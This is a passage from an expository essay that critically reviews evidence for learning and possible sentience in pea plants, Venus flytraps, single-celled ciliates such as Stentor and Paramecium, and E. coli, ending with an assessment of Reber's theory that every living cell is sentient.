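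The original team replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2020) that Markel's test could not have worked. Pavlov's dogs could learn what a sound predicted because food reliably made them salivate, but Markel's seedlings did not reliably grow towards the light. In a second experiment of the team's own, with 83 seedlings, those trained at the wrong point in their daily cycle also didn't reliably grow towards the last light, and they didn't learn. The team suspected that stray light had interfered with Markel's test, in which the pipes stood closer together in a smaller chamber.

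In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, Markel (2020) answered that the original controls are what needs explaining. Experiments on growth towards light usually light the plant from one side for 3 to 24 hours. Seedlings of thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories, have barely started to bend after one hour. The peas got light for only an hour at a time, mostly from above, and had just been lit from the other side. Markel accepted that the background light was brighter than in the original experiment, but it was present only when each seedling's own, much brighter light was on.

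Gagliano's team is right that Markel's experiment was a weak test of whether peas can learn. Markel also used a different variety of pea and fans rated at twice the speed. But if an hour of light doesn't normally control where a pea grows the next day, the original experiment loses the contrast that made its result significant.

Markel also suggested that a breeze might interfere with growth towards the light. Seedlings with a fan would then grow at random, while those without one would follow the last light. That would be close to the 2016 pattern without any learning. Markel found no sign of interference, but the seedlings in that experiment were growing almost at random anyway, so a fan had little to disrupt. A proper test would need seedlings that reliably followed the last light, some of them exposed to a fan that had never predicted anything.

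*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a 2022 review, describes the pea result as unreplicated, and no successful replication seems to have appeared since. Researchers have reported associative learning in other plants. In a 2025 study, *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, a single training session paired ultrasound with drought. Five days later, according to the researchers, one stimulus could produce the gene activity that normally followed the other. They regard this as confirming Gagliano's work, but a change in gene activity is very different from a choice between two arms of a maze.

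*Debunking a myth* (Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues, 2020) points out that an earlier strawberry study had mixed results. Plants that had found nutrients in lit patches later put more mass into lit patches, as predicted, but did not send out more shoots there.

Even if peas do learn this way, that may not show that they feel anything. Gagliano has argued that learning by association requires an organism to judge what is good or bad for it, and that this judgement is a matter of subjective feeling. But the fan and light overlapped in training, so the peas would have shown only simple conditioning. Mallatt and colleagues stress that isolated rat spinal cords can do this too. Even some harder learning seems possible without most of the brain. According to *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, cats without a midbrain or forebrain learned which of two tones predicted a shock, and relearned when the experimenters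 swapped the tones.

### Counting touches and signalling wounds

Plants have fast electrical signals, which is partly why some researchers speak of "plant neurobiology". The Venus flytrap is the best-known case. When an insect bends one of the stiff hairs inside the trap, it sets off an action potential. The trap needs two touches to close at room temperature but only one when it is warmer, according to *Gravity Affects the Closure of the Traps in Dionaea muscipula*. A trapped insect keeps setting off action potentials until it stops moving.

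The flytrap "counts" touches using calcium. Each action potential raises the calcium level inside the trap's cells, which then falls over roughly half a minute. A second touch adds to the calcium remaining from the first, and the trap closes if the total passes a threshold.

As an invented example, suppose each touch adds 1 unit of calcium, half of the calcium disappears every 20 seconds, and the trap closes at 1.5 units. A second touch after 10 seconds brings the total to about 1.7, and the trap shuts. After 40 seconds only 0.25 units are left, so a second touch brings the total to just 1.25 and the trap stays open. This is a form of short-term memory, and it keeps the trap from closing on a single raindrop or speck of dirt. But a leaky bucket that tips over when someone empties two jugs into it in quick succession has short-term memory in the same sense.

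Mimosa uses similar signals. *Potassium extrusion by plant cells* describes how a touch sets off action potentials that raise calcium in the swollen joints of the leaves. Water then moves from the lower part of each joint to the upper part, and the leaflets drop.

Wounds produce a slower signal. When a caterpillar bites a leaf, the damaged cells release glutamate, which also carries signals between neurons in animals. Masatsugu Toyota and colleagues traced the next steps in experiments that Rosciglione (2026) discusses in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*. The glutamate opens channels in the membranes of nearby cells, letting calcium in. The rise in calcium then spreads through the plant's veins to undamaged leaves, which begin producing defensive chemicals within minutes.

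This response probably counts as nociception. Mallatt and colleagues accept that wound signals are the closest thing plants have to the nerve signals that lead to pain, and then compare the two.

| Signal | Usual trigger | Speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Action potential in a plant | Touch, cooling or light | 0.04–0.6 |
| Wound signal in a plant | Cutting or burning | About 0.001 |
| Action potential in an animal | Many | 0.5–100 |
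| Slow pain signal in a person | Injury | 0.5–2 |

A wound signal takes more than a minute and a half to travel ten centimetres, and weakens on the way. After producing one, a plant can't produce another for at least ten minutes, and sometimes for hours. Neurons can encode the strength of a stimulus in how fast they fire, but a signal that occurs a few times a day can't carry information that way.

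How the signals interact matters more than their slowness, since plants do most things slowly and a slow creature might have slow experiences. In the brains of people and other mammals, regions continually send signals back and forth, and many researchers think consciousness depends on this. Mallatt and colleagues report that nobody has found comparable electrical feedback in plants. They also say scientists understand electrical signalling much less well in plants than in animals, so not finding feedback is weaker evidence than it would be in a nematode, whose wiring is known.

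Plants' use of glutamate is also weaker evidence of a similarity to animal minds than it might seem. In plants, glutamate receptors mainly let calcium into cells. Many organisms use the same small set of chemicals for different purposes, and plants could have inherited or adapted glutamate without inheriting anything like a synapse.

### Plants under anaesthetic

Charles Darwin observed that chloroform and ether stopped Venus flytraps and sundews from reacting to touch. Claude Bernard found that ether vapour immobilised Mimosa leaves. According to *Touch, light, wounding*, the plants in these experiments recovered within minutes once the anaesthetic had gone.

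In 2018 Ken Yokawa and colleagues returned to these experiments with modern equipment and found that ether also blocked the flytrap's action potentials. A 2021 paper, *Anaesthetics and plants*, draws on this work to suggest that plants might lose awareness under anaesthesia, as people do.

Scherzer, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that ether stopped signals in a Venus flytrap's touched hair from exciting the rest of the trap (*Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap*). The trap therefore stays open, much as a hand stays still when the nerves in the arm are blocked.

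Ether also affects far more than fast movement. *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana*, published in July 2026, explains that such anaesthetics dissolve into the fatty membranes around cells and bind to many proteins. They disrupt germination and responses to light and wounding. In thale cress, ether stopped seedlings from bending towards light by disturbing the movement of the growth hormone auxin. If losing a response under ether were a sign of losing awareness, germination would also have to count as a sign of awareness.

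An anaesthetic can produce a similar effect in a person and a plant through different mechanisms, so these comparisons can be misleading. Lidocaine, the local anaesthetic that dentists use, numbs a patient's mouth by blocking the sodium channels that nerves need to fire. Plants don't have those channels, but *Effect of the General Anaesthetic Ketamine on Electrical and Ca2+ Signal Propagation* notes that lidocaine still stops Mimosa from folding, presumably by acting on something else. Lidocaine doesn't affect the flytrap.

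*Anaesthetics and plants* accepts that anaesthetics act on many molecules, but argues that this is no reason to leave plants out of research on how the drugs work. That seems right, because plants could be useful for studying how ether blocks electrical signals even if they feel nothing. But it doesn't follow that plants have any awareness to lose. Doctors can compare what people report remembering from an operation with what the drug did to their brains, whereas researchers studying a flytrap have only the movement and the signal that causes it.

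### Whether plants need anything like a brain

Taiz and colleagues put the probability that plants are conscious at "effectively nil". They rely on a survey by Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who looked for the level of brain complexity at which consciousness appears in animals. Only vertebrates, arthropods such as insects and crabs, and cephalopods such as octopuses met their criteria.

According to Mongabay's *Are plants conscious?* (2019), Gagliano objected that scientists can't uncritically apply criteria for animal consciousness to plants. This is a reasonable complaint about any test that requires a brain. Maher's *Experiment Rather Than Define* similarly criticises Taiz and colleagues for giving definitions too large a role. But an animal-based test isn't arbitrary, because animals are the only organisms in which anyone has been able to study the difference between conscious and unconscious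 processing. Those who reject the test still need another way to tell whether a plant is conscious.

František Baluška and colleagues proposed that the root tip is a "brain-like command center", building on a comparison that Darwin made in 1880. Taiz and colleagues reply that shoot tips and leaves also direct growth elsewhere in the plant, so there is no reason to single out the root. The proposed command centre is also an unlikely place to store memories, because growth pushes all the cells in a maize root out of that zone about every 4.7 hours, according to Mallatt and colleagues.

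Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2021), in *Consciousness and cognition in plants*, are more cautious. They ask scientists not to rule out plant consciousness in advance, but say they aren't making a positive argument for it. They suggest that if consciousness evolved because it helped animals survive, plants might have evolved their own form of it. They also point to several theories of consciousness that they think do not depend on neurons, and to plant behaviour that looks more flexible than a reflex. Other proponents go further and claim that every living cell is sentient.

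One of their examples is dodder, a parasitic vine that finds its hosts by smell. It grows towards tomato or wheat when only one is present, but prefers tomato, the more nutritious host, when both are. In another example, roots growing down into increasingly salty jelly turned upwards, against their usual response to gravity, before they reached the saltiest layer.

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo describe this as decision-making. It may be, in the sense that several influences combine to determine one outcome. But nematodes also combine influences, the smell of food and the threat of drying out, and Brown and Birch see no evidence of feeling in how they do so. The vine could choose tomato over wheat because it responds more strongly to tomato, without comparing the two. Researchers would learn more by varying the reward and the harm together. For instance, they could test whether roots starved of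 a nutrient will grow through more salt to reach it, and then look for the mechanism.

Their most interesting example is the mallow *Lavatera cretica*, whose leaves follow the sun by day and turn at night to face where it will rise. They keep doing this for several days without sunlight. Mallatt and colleagues claim that plants only follow a trail of stimuli and have never shown behaviour that anticipates a goal. The mallow is an exception to at least the first part of this claim, but an internal clock and a stored direction would be enough to explain its behaviour. The hunting spiders that Mallatt and colleagues use for comparison did something much harder. They looked at two routes from a tower, climbed down to where they could no longer see the prey, and usually took the route that led to it, though they had never seen the apparatus before.

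### Birch's two challenges

Birch argues that we can't infer sentience from flexible growth. Plants can change how they grow to suit their circumstances, an ability called developmental plasticity. In a time-lapse film, a climbing bean shoot can look as if it is searching for something. Animal embryos show remarkable plasticity too, but scientists don't treat this as evidence that embryos feel anything. In animals, sentience results from development and almost never guides it.

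A plant's growth counts as evidence of sentience only if sentience guides development in plants, which it doesn't do in animals. Birch compares that assumption to proposing that animal embryos have a second form of sentience before they have a nervous system. Nobody can rule that out, but there is no positive evidence for it.

This comparison is a little unfair to plants. A plant grows towards light and water for much the same reason that an animal walks towards food, whereas an embryo doesn't grow in order to find anything. Some plant behaviour, such as a flytrap snapping shut, isn't growth. But these differences only show that plant behaviour should be judged by the same tests as animal behaviour, and so far plants have done poorly on them.

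Birch sets proponents of plant sentience two challenges. The first is to produce experimental results like those that changed scientists' minds about invertebrates. For example, an octopus injected with acid tends the wound, learns to avoid the chamber where it felt the effects, and comes to prefer a chamber where it received a local anaesthetic. The second is to find a structure in plants comparable to the parts of insect and octopus brains that might support sentience. Someone who thinks that feeling needs no such structure could reject the second challenge, but the first doesn't depend on anatomy. Until someone meets these challenges, Birch counts plants as neither sentience candidates nor investigation priorities.

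Recent work hasn't met either challenge. *G. T. Fechner (1848)*, a paper from February 2026, sympathetically revisits the German scientist Gustav Fechner's argument that plants are sentient. It treats habituation in *Mimosa* as confirmed, and as support for the view that plants, without nerves, can do what animals do with them. That may be true of habituation, but habituation was never good evidence of feeling in animals.

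Rosciglione, writing in September 2026, thinks that a plant can have a minimal, non-conscious form of cognition if it combines several signals, responds flexibly and uses information beyond the immediate stimulus. In the 2025 master's thesis *Do Plants Have Cognition?*, Florka denies that plants have even this minimal cognition. Florka finds no evidence or theoretical reason to attribute sentience to them, but accepts that the science of consciousness is too undeveloped to rule it out for certain.

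An undated blog post, *Plant Sentience and the Precautionary Principle*, argues more broadly that robots and software can already learn, remember and communicate, so finding that plants do too barely raises the probability that they feel. Taken alone, this argument would also count against much of the evidence for sentience in crabs and bees, since engineers could build machines that imitate the behaviour it relies on. The argument works better against plants because they have no brains, whereas the case for crabs and bees also rests on their brains, which resemble, in some relevant ways, those of animals that almost certainly feel pain.

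Researchers could in principle run a plant version of the octopus experiment by putting seedlings in a Y-shaped pipe, wounding some of them, and supplying one arm with a substance that weakens wound signals. They would then test whether only the wounded seedlings later grew towards a cue that had accompanied the substance. Ether would be a poor choice, since it stops seedlings from bending towards anything. A drug that blocked the glutamate-sensitive channels might work, if it didn't affect growth. Even a positive result would be open to Irvine's objection about lame chickens, that the reward need not involve any felt relief. But it would be much closer to the evidence that persuaded people about octopuses than any evidence from plants so far.

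## Stentor and Paramecium: can a single cell learn?

A ciliate has to find food, avoid harm and reproduce with only one cell. Ciliates are large for single cells, and some are visible to the naked eye. According to *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, *Lacrymaria* hunts with a long, flexible neck, and *Euplotes* walks on leg-like bundles of cilia, the tiny hairs that most ciliates swim with. *Stentor roeseli* eats rotifers, which are animals with about a thousand cells and a nervous system.

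Biologists have argued for more than a century about whether ciliates also learn. The evidence for habituation is now very good, but the evidence that they can link one event with another is much weaker.

### How a Paramecium backs away

When a swimming *Paramecium* runs into something, it jerks backwards, spins and swims off in a new direction. The collision opens channels in the membrane at the front of the cell, which let in a little calcium. The resulting shift in voltage across the membrane opens more calcium channels, producing an action potential. The extra calcium makes the cilia beat in the opposite direction, so the cell reverses. As the cell clears the calcium, the cilia go back to their normal beat. A touch at the rear lets potassium out instead, which shifts the voltage the other way and makes the cell swim forwards faster.

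Neurons also use voltage changes to let calcium in, which is why one review is titled *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"*. The comparison fits the electrical machinery, but flytraps have action potentials too, and backing away from an obstacle doesn't require memory.

### Jennings's Stentor and its replication

In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described a more complicated response in *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped ciliate that usually anchors itself to algae with mucus. He repeatedly squirted a red powder called carmine at its mouth. The cell first bent away, then reversed its cilia, then contracted onto its anchor, and finally let go and swam off. Jennings took care to rule out fatigue and concluded that "after experience the organism reacts in a more effective way than before".

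In 1967 two psychologists, Reynierse and Walsh, reported that they couldn't reproduce the sequence Jennings had described. They had used *Stentor coeruleus* because they were unable to get *S. roeseli*. *S. coeruleus* prefers to swim freely, and it left as soon as the carmine arrived. Specialists dismissed Jennings's account despite the difference in species.

Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, finally used the right species, which a supplier had collected from a pond on an English golf course. Carmine rarely had an effect, so they used tiny plastic beads in water containing sodium azide, a toxic preservative. They made 57 videos of about 70 cells and noted the order of each cell's responses.

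Few cells went through the whole sequence, so the researchers tested for a general tendency. They calculated how many standard deviations each count was from the result expected of a fair coin (the Z score). Chance alone rarely gives a score above 2.

| Test | Count | Expected from a coin | Z score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells that detached had contracted earlier | 44 of 44 | 22 | 6.6 |
| Cells that detached had bent or altered their cilia earlier | 30 of 44 | 22 | 2.4 |
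| Cells that contracted, and also bent or altered their cilia, contracted later | 40 of 44 | 22 | 5.4 |

The last row is the best evidence for a hierarchy because only it tests the order of behaviors. Detaching ends the sequence, so the first row shows only that contraction is common among cells that detach. Contraction was also common among cells that stayed, since all but one of the cells in the study contracted at some point.

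Dexter and colleagues also found that the cells seemed to choose between staying and leaving at random. Of the 44 cells that eventually detached, about half were still attached after one contraction, a quarter after two, and so on, as if each cell tossed a coin after every contraction. A cell that was learning that contraction didn't work should become more likely to leave with each failure, but these cells showed no sign of that. Another 26 cells stayed attached for as long as the researchers watched, including one that contracted 20 times. When these are included, the chance of leaving after any given contraction was lower than half.

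The experiment shows that Jennings described real behaviour, but whether it depends on memory is less clear. Dexter and colleagues acknowledge that azide might have built up around the cells over several pulses. If so, a cell that bends away from weak irritation and contracts at strong irritation would produce much the same sequence without remembering anything. The researchers regard the hierarchy as a form of decision-making, distinct from both habituation and conditioning.

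### Habituation to taps

*S. coeruleus* was the wrong species for testing Jennings's claims, but it has proved very useful for studying habituation. An anchored cell contracts into a ball when something jolts it, and it stops feeding while contracted. *Habituation as optimal filtering* points out that the cell lives in turbulent ponds, where contracting at every harmless disturbance would waste a lot of feeding time.

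In 1969 David Wood showed that Stentor cells stop contracting when tapped repeatedly. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* reports a much larger experiment, in which cells received 60 taps, rested for one to five hours, and then received another 60. There were 12 conditions, with 100 cells in each. With taps a minute apart, a typical cell was half as likely to contract after about 11 taps. After an hour's rest, the cells had recovered about 70% of their original tendency to contract, and then took about 36% fewer taps to lose half of it again.

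| Feature of habituation in animals | In *Stentor coeruleus* |
|---|---|
| The response weakens with repetition | Yes |
| It recovers after a rest | Yes, though only partly after an hour |
| It weakens faster the second time | Yes, but less so after longer rests |
| It weakens faster when stimuli are more frequent | Yes in minutes, but not in number of taps |
| A stronger stimulus still produces a response | Yes |

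Fatigue doesn't explain this, because Wood found that habituation depended on how many taps a cell received and not on how often it contracted. The usual definition of habituation also excludes sensory adaptation, which is harder to rule out because the leading explanation is that the channels that detect touch become less responsive.

That definition suits animals, whose sense organs are separate from the neurons that store most memories. In a single cell, the touch channels may be the only sensible place to store a memory of taps. The faster relearning is a better reason to call this learning, because it shows that some change in the cell lasts after much of the original response has returned. This could happen if each tap fills a store of some chemical that drains quickly, and that store slowly fills a second one that drains over hours.

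Researchers have begun to identify the chemistry behind this learning. In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) used drugs to stop cells from making new proteins. This tends to impair lasting memories in animals, but the *Stentor* cells habituated faster. According to Gadye's *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, the cells seem to learn by attaching chemical tags to proteins they already have. The proposed pathway involves calcium and an enzyme that also helps store memories in animal neurons. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) suggests that learning may be a fundamental feature of life.

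The more widespread habituation is, the weaker it is as evidence of feeling. In *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells*, Bonzanni, Rouleau and colleagues (2020) engineered human embryonic kidney cells to respond electrically to light. The response shrank with repeated flashes and recovered when the flashes stopped, and a cell's history of flashes affected its later responses. The slime mould *Physarum*, a giant single cell, can learn to ignore an unpleasant chemical and pass this learning to another slime mould by fusing with it. This kind of memory may be little more than the amount of some substance in the cell.

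### Gelber's baited wire

Associative learning would be more impressive. The best-known claim for it in a ciliate comes from the psychologist Beatrice Gelber. *Paramecium* eats bacteria, and in 1952 Gelber reported that it could learn to approach a wire that had carried them.

Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, describe how Beatrice Gelber trained *Paramecium*. She repeatedly lowered a wire into a dish of the cells for 15 seconds at a time, coating it with bacteria on every third trial. When she later lowered a clean wire, more cells clung to it than before training. Untrained cells and cells exposed only to clean wires showed no such change. In later work she found that the effect disappeared when she tested the cells in the dark, which suggested that they were responding to a visual cue, perhaps the wire's shadow or reflection.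 The effect lasted at least three hours if she spaced out the training trials, but not if she ran them close together.

Donald Jensen, another psychologist who worked with *Paramecium*, thought the cells were just gathering where the wire had left food. He found large numbers of bacteria near the wire after training and few farther away. Gelber replied that she stirred the dish between trials and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. Katz and Deterline then repeated her experiment and got the same result, but the effect disappeared when they stirred the dish vigorously before a final test.

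Gershman and colleagues explain the effect of stirring differently. An animal that has learned that a sound predicts food will stop responding to the sound if food becomes just as common without it. Stirring spreads bacteria through the dish, so the wire no longer predicts where they are. This is possible, but animals usually need a lot of experience to learn that a signal has become useless, and Katz and Deterline stirred only once. Leftover bacteria are a simpler explanation. A psychologist sympathetic to Gelber made a better objection, that even a well-trained rat might not run a maze right after being shaken.

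Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber "convincingly demonstrated" conditioning. That seems too strong, because her control cells never received bacteria at times unrelated to the wire. Researchers could avoid the dispute over leftover bacteria by moving trained cells to clean fluid before the test. Gershman is more persuasive about why nobody settled the matter decades ago. In The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn?*, he said the criticism stuck "because it fit with people's predisposition" to assume that single cells can't learn.

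### Shocks, tubes and paired taps

A later experiment avoided the problem of leftover food by using shocks. Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, sucked single cells into glass tubes a centimetre long and glued the apparatus to a loudspeaker. Each trial was a four-second vibration, with an electric shock during the last two seconds. The shock always made the cell jerk backward and spin, as it does after a collision. The vibration alone rarely did so at first, but after several pairings the cells often jerked or spun before the shock arrived.

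The response faded when the vibration came without shocks, and returned when the pairings resumed. Trained cells also did better than untrained ones a day later. In one comparison, ten control cells that received the vibrations and shocks at separate times showed no increase in responding. But the vibration came seven seconds after a shock in those cells, compared with 16 seconds in the paired cells, so the control cells might not have recovered from the shock.

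A second comparison is more convincing because 15 control cells received the same number of vibrations and shocks, but on independent random schedules. The 15 cells that received vibrations paired with shocks still responded much more. This is the best of the older evidence for association in a ciliate, but the groups were small and the result needs a modern replication in which the scorers don't know how each cell was trained.

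Other apparent cases of learning have had simpler explanations. *Paramecium* gets faster at escaping from a narrow tube over repeated trials, as if it had learned which movements get it out. When Hinkle and Wood tested *Stentor* in a similar way in 1994, the cells swam downwards more often over time even when the only exit was at the top, so they were not doing it because it had helped them escape.

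Interest has revived in the past few years. De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) reported conditioning in amoebae in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*. Money (2026) writes in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution* that the amoebae learned to find food from its position in an electric field.

Gershman's group has since reported associative learning in *S. coeruleus*, which nobody had found in the species before. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the researchers gave cells a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, repeating the pair every 45 seconds. Over roughly the first ten pairs, the cells came to contract at the weak tap, but this response then gradually faded.

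The strong taps might only have sensitised the cells. To rule this out, researchers need to give a control group of cells the same weak and strong taps at unrelated times, as the sea anemone experiments did with lights and shocks. Refractor doesn't mention such a group.

If the result holds, it will also raise a problem for the ranking of kinds of learning. The weak tap ends before the strong one begins, so this has the form of trace conditioning, which some researchers connect with awareness in people. But calcium from the weak tap could easily linger inside the cell for a second, so the two signals would overlap without the cell having to hold anything in mind. The same could be true of short gaps in other organisms, so a gap between stimuli is useful evidence only if it is longer than the leftover effects of the first stimulus.

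### A neuron that learns by itself

Even if ciliates do learn associations, the case for their sentience is weaker than the case for dogs, which rests on behavior and on a brain that closely resembles a human one. Jennings thought that if an amoeba were a large animal, people would credit it with pleasure, pain and hunger on the same basis as they do a dog. He was probably right about how people would react, but an amoeba the size of a dog would still have no brain.

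An experiment on the sea slug *Aplysia* lets us consider learning separately from the rest of the animal. The slug bites at seaweed, and bites more often if a reward follows. Brembs, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2002), in *Operant Reward Learning in Aplysia*, trained slugs in this way and found lasting changes in a neuron called B51, which is active when the slug swallows food. They then removed B51 and kept it alive in a dish, where they made it fire and immediately gave it dopamine, a chemical that carries reward signals in the slug. The isolated neuron became more excitable, much as B51 had in the trained slugs.

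This is a simple form of operant conditioning, with the neuron's firing as the action and dopamine as the reward. If B51 isn't a realistic candidate for sentience, then operant conditioning this simple is not a sign of sentience in anything, including a ciliate. Conversely, someone who is sure that operant conditioning is a sign of sentience should take seriously the possibility that a B51 neuron in a dish feels something.

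B51 is hard to accept as a sentience candidate. Other neurons can probably change in similar ways, so a single slug would contain thousands of possible subjects, and a human brain billions. B51 would also fail Birch's definition of a candidate, since nobody knows what would be good or bad for a neuron in a dish.

Rejecting simple learning as a sign of sentience can look circular, because it assumes that a lone neuron feels nothing. Irvine's argument about the nematode had the same weakness. Here, however, the rejection has some independent support from evidence that people can learn simple associations without awareness, though that evidence doesn't prove that the neurons involved feel nothing.

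An animal can still merit investigation even if we discount this kind of learning as evidence of sentience. Birch counts gastropods, the group that includes slugs and snails, as investigation priorities. More demanding learning, or other markers, could still make a slug a candidate for sentience. It is much less clear what further evidence could make a ciliate a candidate, since it has no nerves.

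Someone who thinks *Paramecium* is sentient might reply that B51 is the wrong comparison. A neuron is part of an animal that feeds and protects it, whereas a ciliate has to look after itself. This difference might explain why a ciliate would have feelings and a neuron would not. But then the argument depends on the ciliate's independence, and learning adds little to it. Bacteria are independent too, and some theorists go further and hold that every living cell is sentient.

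## Bacteria and the claim that every cell is sentient

Bacteria are smaller and simpler than ciliates. Biologists can explain almost molecule by molecule how one bacterium, *Escherichia coli*, finds food, so it is a good case for asking what a feeling in a single cell would consist of. The answer matters for a theory from the psychologist Arthur Reber and his colleagues that sentience began with the first cells and that every living cell has it.

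### How *E. coli* finds food

*E. coli* is a rod about two thousandths of a millimetre long that lives in the guts of mammals. It swims with five to ten flagella, long filaments spun by tiny motors. *Neurobiological emergentism* (Feinberg, 2025) describes its two kinds of movement. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the cell swims smoothly forwards, which is called a run. When they switch to clockwise, the filaments pull in different directions and the cell tumbles, which leaves it facing a new direction. A run typically lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

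The cell can't aim its tumbles, and it is too short to compare the concentration of food at its two ends reliably. It moves towards food by tumbling less often when conditions are improving. This is chemotaxis, movement guided by chemicals, and it works in three steps:

1. **Detection.** Each cell has about 10,000 chemical receptors, according to Nesin and Chandrankunnel (2025), in *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria*. The receptors span the cell's membrane, and different types respond to different things, such as sugars or acidity.
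2. **Signalling.** An enzyme attached to the receptors puts phosphate groups on a small protein called CheY, a reaction known as phosphorylation. CheY with a phosphate drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphates, which stops old signals from building up. When food binds to a receptor, the enzyme slows down, less CheY carries a phosphate, and the run continues for longer.
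3. **Memory.** Other enzymes slowly add small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, or remove them. Extra methyl groups cancel out the effect of the food, so that within seconds of a modest rise in concentration the cell is tumbling at its usual rate again.

Methylation lags behind changes in food concentration, so the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, while the food bound to the receptors reflects the current concentration. The signal to the motors depends on the difference between the two.

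Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second, and that the concentration of food rises by 1 unit every 10 micrometres. Every half second, the cell compares the current concentration with the one half a second earlier. The chance that it tumbles is one in three if the concentration has risen and one in two if it has fallen.

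| Direction | Half a second ago | Now | Chance of a tumble | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the food | 100 | 101 | 1 in 3 | 1.5 seconds, or 30 micrometres |
| Away from the food | 100 | 99 | 1 in 2 | 1 second, or 20 micrometres |

Each tumble is equally likely to point the cell toward the food or away from it. On average, one run in each direction together take 2.5 seconds and leave the cell 10 micrometres closer to the food. That is a drift of 4 micrometres per second, or about 120 body lengths a minute, ignoring the time spent tumbling. Without the comparison, runs in both directions would be equally long and the cell would make no progress on average.

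### What in this could be a feeling

The level of phosphorylated CheY is probably the best candidate for something like an unpleasant feeling in bacteria. It is high when conditions are getting worse and low when they are getting better, and it changes what the cell does next, much as unpleasant feelings do in people. But a quantity can track what is good or bad for a system without the system feeling anything, as in a heating controller that compares the current temperature with the temperature a minute ago.

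Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, point out that a fairly simple set of equations describes the whole process, and conclude that this leaves no place for consciousness. That conclusion goes too far because, as with the nematode's circuits, a known mechanism makes the behaviour weaker evidence of feeling but doesn't rule feeling out.

### The theory that every cell is sentient

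Reber's theory, the Cellular Basis of Consciousness, began when he watched a caterpillar eat a basil plant and could not stop feeling that it had a mind (Reber 2016, *Caterpillars, consciousness and the origins of mind*). He proposed that any organism has the foundations of a mind if it has flexible cell walls, is sensitive to its surroundings and can move about. He meant this to include bacteria but not plants or fungi, whose cell walls are rigid.

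This boundary was hard to defend. A commentary, *Reber's caterpillar offers no help*, pointed out that many plants send and respond to chemical signals and can do more than bacteria. Most bacteria also have fairly stiff walls. By 2023, Reber, Miller and colleagues had dropped the restriction in *The CBC theory and its entailments*. They now claim that all living things, and only living things, are conscious and have experiences with valence.

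People who claim that every cell is sentient use "sentience", "consciousness" and "cognition" as loose synonyms, which makes it unclear what some of their claims mean. Jablonka and Ginsburg, in *Living and Experiencing*, suspect that people who attribute sentience to all life may lack a word for something else. Every organism maintains itself, keeps a boundary with its surroundings and reacts differently to stimuli it causes itself than to other stimuli. If "sentience" meant only that, bacteria would have it, but it wouldn't follow that they feel pleasure or pain.

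The main argument for the theory is evolutionary. Most researchers start with human minds and then ask which other species have minds. Reber and colleagues think this approach is bound to fail, because wherever the search stops, someone has to explain how a sentient species evolved from ancestors that felt nothing. They call this the emergentist's dilemma. Evolution usually modifies what already exists, so they think it more likely that the first cells were sentient and that every later mind evolved from theirs.

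Evolution builds on precursors, but a precursor doesn't need to have the trait it leads to. Birds' wings evolved from limbs that weren't used for flight. Feelings could likewise have evolved from signals that involved no feeling.

Reber and colleagues also find it inconceivable that unfeeling, gene-driven mechanisms could explain everything bacteria do. They argue that sensing, learning, navigating and building colonies would then each have had to evolve separately. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that they never assumed these abilities evolved separately. Theories of the origin of life describe complex chemical systems coming together and evolving jointly, and none requires the first cells to feel anything.

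The theory also needs to identify what in a cell produces experience. *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains* (Baluška, Miller and Reber, 2021) points to general features of cells, such as the electrically excitable membrane. The 2023 paper adds the cytoskeleton, a scaffold of protein filaments inside the cell, and sets three requirements for consciousness: an outer membrane, a cell-wide system for taking in and assessing information, and a memory the cell can use. *E. coli* seems to meet all three through chemotaxis alone. But these are requirements for sensing and responding, which everyone agrees bacteria do, and the paper doesn't explain why meeting them should produce an experience.

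Reber and colleagues conclude that no computer can be conscious, because only living cells meet the requirements. In 2016, Reber argued that minds depend on biological material, and that a program can beat people at poker without knowing anything about the game. That may be right, but if skilful play isn't evidence of a mind in a program, it is hard to see why swimming towards sugar is evidence of one in a bacterium. A defender could answer that bacteria share ancestors with people and programs don't. The argument would then rest on ancestry, and the abilities of bacteria would add little.

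Birch counts large language models as investigation priorities, but not single-celled organisms. Biologists already have a solid understanding of how cells work and don't expect cells to change rapidly, whereas AI systems may change quickly in ways that are hard to see from outside.

### Learning, decisions and free will

Critics have complained about a lack of evidence from the start. In *Cellular basis of consciousness*, a 2016 commentary, Key argued that the theory rested on supposition and false premises and explained and predicted little about experience. Reber replied that all the other commentators had seen at least some virtue in the idea, which is somewhat encouraging but doesn't supply a prediction. When Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg also objected to the lack of supporting data, Reber agreed and offered a partial remedy.

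Much of the evidence supporters now cite concerns learning. Reber and colleagues say that bacteria learn by association, and Robinson and colleagues think this claim probably refers to cases like the following. When *E. coli* gets warmer, it turns on genes it needs to live without oxygen, even if there is still plenty of oxygen. Warmth and a lack of oxygen go together in a mammal's gut, so the cell is preparing for the lack of oxygen that usually follows.

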